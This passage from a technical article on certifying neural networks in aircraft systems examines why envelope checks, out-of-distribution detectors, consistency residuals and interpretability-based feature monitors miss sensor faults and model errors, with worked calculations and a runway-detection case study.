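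The drift changes the residual from 0 to -1 degree, which is within the training range. It moves the input by only 1/29, or about 0.03, in scaled distance. If the true input was within 0.16 of a training record, the faulty input is still within 0.20 of that record. Tighter limits would catch the drift, but they would also reject many healthy readings in the training data.

### Model errors on correct inputs

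A network can also give a wrong output when all its sensor inputs are correct. One cause is a sparse pocket, a part of the envelope with only a few training examples. Training usually minimises the average squared error, and large errors on a few records have little effect on that average. Suppose the network is typically wrong by 0.3 degrees, but by 2 degrees on the 20 of its 10,000 training records that lie in a sparse pocket. Those 20 records add 20 × 2²/10,000 = 0.008 to the average squared error, while the rest contribute about 0.09. Removing the errors in the pocket would reduce the average by less than a tenth.

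A box or a hull accepts inputs from a sparse pocket if there are data around it. A distance check can reject them if it requires neighbours from several flights and the pocket has data from too few. It also helps to leave out stored examples on which the network has a large error.

Wrong labels are harder to find. If a processing mistake shifted the recorded elevator corrections on some flights by 2 degrees, the network would learn the shifted values. The inputs would be correct, so no check on them could reveal the problem. A test on other flights processed the same way would confirm the wrong values. Developers need correct values from an independent source, such as a physical calculation.

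Missing input variables cause errors that no amount of training on the same inputs can remove. Suppose that for one set of four inputs, the right elevator correction is 1 degree with flaps retracted and 3 degrees with flaps extended. The network does not receive the flap setting, so it has to give the same answer in both cases. If 90% of the training records have retracted flaps, the answer with the lowest average squared error is:

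0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 degrees

The network is then wrong by 0.2 degrees with flaps retracted and by 1.8 degrees with flaps extended. A check on those four inputs gives the same result in both cases, wherever the developers draw the boundary. Even the model scope becomes unclear, because its definition assumes each input has one right answer. An envelope check can help only if it also includes the flap setting.

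Adversarial changes are small alterations to an input, designed to cause an error. They are most effective with images, because tiny changes to many pixels can add up. Suppose one unit of a network computes a weighted sum of 19 million pixel values, each between 0 and 255, and the weights have an average size of 0.00001. Changing every value by one level, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the sum by 19,000,000 × 0.00001 = 190. The average brightness changes by at most one level, so limits on brightness are unlikely to detect the alteration.

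Dario and colleagues call inputs that could cause a failure "data threats" and note that some failures come from faults that cannot be represented in the input. For example, a memory error could change one of the network's weights in flight, and the aircraft would then be running a different network from the one the training envelope describes.

### Familiar inputs with wrong answers

Guérin and colleagues measured how many errors would remain even if a check recognised every unfamiliar input. They knew which data set each test image came from, so they could simulate a detector that accepted every image from the ordinary test set and rejected all others. They used three sets of small photographs as ordinary data, nine sets of unfamiliar images for each, and two network designs, making 54 combinations. The unfamiliar images showed new kinds of content, had lower image quality or contained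 adversarial changes.

With new kinds of content, the simulated detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. The errors it missed were on ordinary images, which it accepted. It missed a larger share with degraded images and adversarial changes, and it also rejected many degraded images that the network classified correctly.

The size of the gap depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a fraction q of inputs is unfamiliar and the network gets all of them wrong, while its error rate on ordinary inputs is e. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs then catches this share of all errors:

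q/(q + (1 − q)e)

| Unfamiliar inputs | Error rate on ordinary inputs | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5% | 93% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% |

A test with equal numbers of ordinary and unfamiliar images can make the detector look better than it is. But detecting unfamiliar inputs is most useful when the network is already very accurate on ordinary ones, because most of its errors may then come from unfamiliar inputs.

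Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. The ranking changed when they scored the monitors on catching errors instead of detecting unfamiliar images. The box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues clearly caught the largest share of errors, but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar images. For five of the six monitors, Guérin's team chose the threshold that gave the best score on the test itself, so these monitors would probably do worse in service. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), which studies how to choose such thresholds, also judges monitors by whether they reject wrong predictions.

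Leaving misclassified training images out of the boxes improves error detection slightly. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Henzinger and colleagues already excluded such images, and Guérin and colleagues measured the benefit. Across the 54 combinations, the exclusion raised the average share of errors that a simplified box monitor caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of its rejections that were justified stayed at about 68%. For a box on physical inputs, however, removing badly handled records changes the limits only if those records are the most extreme ones, so a sparse region in the middle remains inside the box.

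Guérin and colleagues acknowledge that monitors for unfamiliar inputs and monitors for errors work the same way and differ only in how researchers evaluate them. Scoring a check on how well it detects the model's errors therefore gives it no new information. In conditions that nobody has recorded, an input's unfamiliarity may be the only warning.

### The precedent of range checks

A defender of envelope checks could reply that engineers still use range checks, which also miss faults that stay within limits. The altimeter figures partly support this. A validity flag is as simple as a range check and missed 18% of the incidents in 2008, but few engineers would remove it for that reason.

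A conventional system usually supplements the range check with duplicate sensors, comparisons between them and a crew that can intervene, but those layers can fail too. In 2004, Boeing reviewed two cases in which a 737's autothrottle had gone into its landing mode at 2,100 and 1,200 feet because of altimeter readings of -7 and -8 feet. It concluded that this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots would have enough warnings to recover. The Dutch Safety Board disagreed. Developers who accept in-envelope faults because they expect another layer to catch them need evidence that it will do so in time.

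The precedent is weaker for model errors. Engineers specify and verify a conventional function separately, rather than relying on a range check to show that its output is right. The Board found in tests that when the autothrottle received a height marked as normal, it responded as its designers intended, so an engineer could have predicted the thrust reduction from the specification. For a neural network, the envelope check is often part of the argument that the output is right, so the success of range checks elsewhere is no defence if the network is wrong inside the envelope.

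### How far consistency checks reduce the gap

Consistency checks such as the residual leave less room for hidden sensor faults. For the invented network, a box from -4 to 25 degrees can hide a vane error of up to 29 degrees. The residual limits reduce that maximum to 3 degrees, which occurs when a fault moves the residual from its correct value of 1.5 degrees to -1.5.

A smaller hidden error also limits the harm. The network's output may be right for the reading but wrong for the aircraft's true state. In the earlier distance example, the network's error was at most 0.9 degrees for accepted inputs, and the right answer changed by at most L₂ = 1 degree per unit of scaled distance. A vane error of v degrees therefore raises the bound to:

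0.9 + v/29

| Hidden vane error | Bound on the output error |
|---|---|
| 1°, the drift | 0.93° |
| 3°, the most that the residual limits can hide | 1.00° |
| 29°, the most that the box can hide | 1.90° |

With a tolerance of 1 degree, the undetected drift is harmless, but the largest error that the residual limits can miss uses up the whole margin. Developers can do this calculation for each sensor to decide how tight its consistency limits must be. The calculation requires a credible value for L₂, which may not exist near the stall.

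Averaging can reduce the gap further. Over ten minutes of cruise, gusts and noise largely cancel, so the average residual of a healthy aircraft should be close to zero. A constant vane error of 1 degree would move it to about -1 degree. The developers would first have to measure how much this average varies between healthy flights. The method is also too slow to catch a fault that begins during a landing.

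Consistency checks need at least one correct, independent source. If a sensor fault changes two inputs but preserves the relation between them, the residual does not change. For example, if a faulty inertial sensor adds 5 degrees to both pitch and flight-path angle, the errors cancel when one angle is subtracted from the other. Consistency checks also do not detect model errors. When all the readings are correct, the residual can be zero even though the network gives the wrong answer because of bad training labels or sparse training data near that input.

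### Monitoring the features inside the network

A monitor that examines the network's internal values is more likely to catch model errors. The internal box check performed best of the three in the runway trial, but all three together still accepted errors on 10.5% of images.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, published in May 2026, describes a monitor that checks for particular features. A team at Stanford University trained a network on LARD 2.0 images to locate the four corners of a runway. The network divides each image into 256 patches and represents each patch with 384 numbers. The team then found 512 patterns, called atoms, and approximated each patch's numbers as a weighted sum of eight of them.

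Some atoms respond to features of the runway, such as threshold markings and tarmac edges, and others to the appearance of a particular image source. To separate them without labelling each by hand, the team measured how often each atom was active in images from the four LARD 2.0 sources. It classed the half with the most even activity across the sources as content and the other half as style. Content atoms accounted for about 82% of the influence on the network's output.

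That percentage is weak evidence of accuracy. A second network, not pretrained on other images, had nearly the same percentage (80%), but its median error was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first.

The monitor has a set of atoms with positive weights and adds up the weights of those active in an image. It accepts the network's answer only if the total is high enough, so an image with none of these atoms fails by default. In one configuration it used 34 of the 512 atoms, and 78% of those were content atoms. A random image with a runway scored higher than a random image without one about 96% of the time.

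The monitor detected missing runways well, but the test did not measure whether it catches wrong answers on images that contain a runway. The team made its negative examples by cropping images so that all four runway corners lay outside the frame. The network cannot succeed on such images, and an earlier stage that finds the runway should normally keep them from reaching it.

Smaller errors also matter because, as the team notes, an error of more than two pixels can put the aircraft's estimated position wrong by hundreds of metres. The network's median error was 1.9 pixels, which the team considers typically acceptable, but this means the error was close to or above two pixels on about half the test images. Those images may still contain all the necessary runway features. The team could test whether the monitor detects such errors by comparing the monitor's score with the measured pixel error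 on images it already has.

Separating content from style can fail if all four image sources share a property, such as clear skies, because an atom that responds to that property will look like content. The monitor might then reject a cloudy image that the network handles well, or accept an image because its sky is clear. The team tested only one task and one kind of network, and has not yet studied whether retraining produces similar atoms.

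Parallel runways are particularly difficult. About 64% of the LARD 2.0 images come from airports with parallel runways, and the team paints a small coloured square in a corner of the image to indicate which runway the network should find. If the network locates the left runway when the crew has selected the right one, the monitor will probably accept the answer because the markings and edges are real. Detecting this error requires comparing the answer with the aircraft's position or the runway selected for landing.
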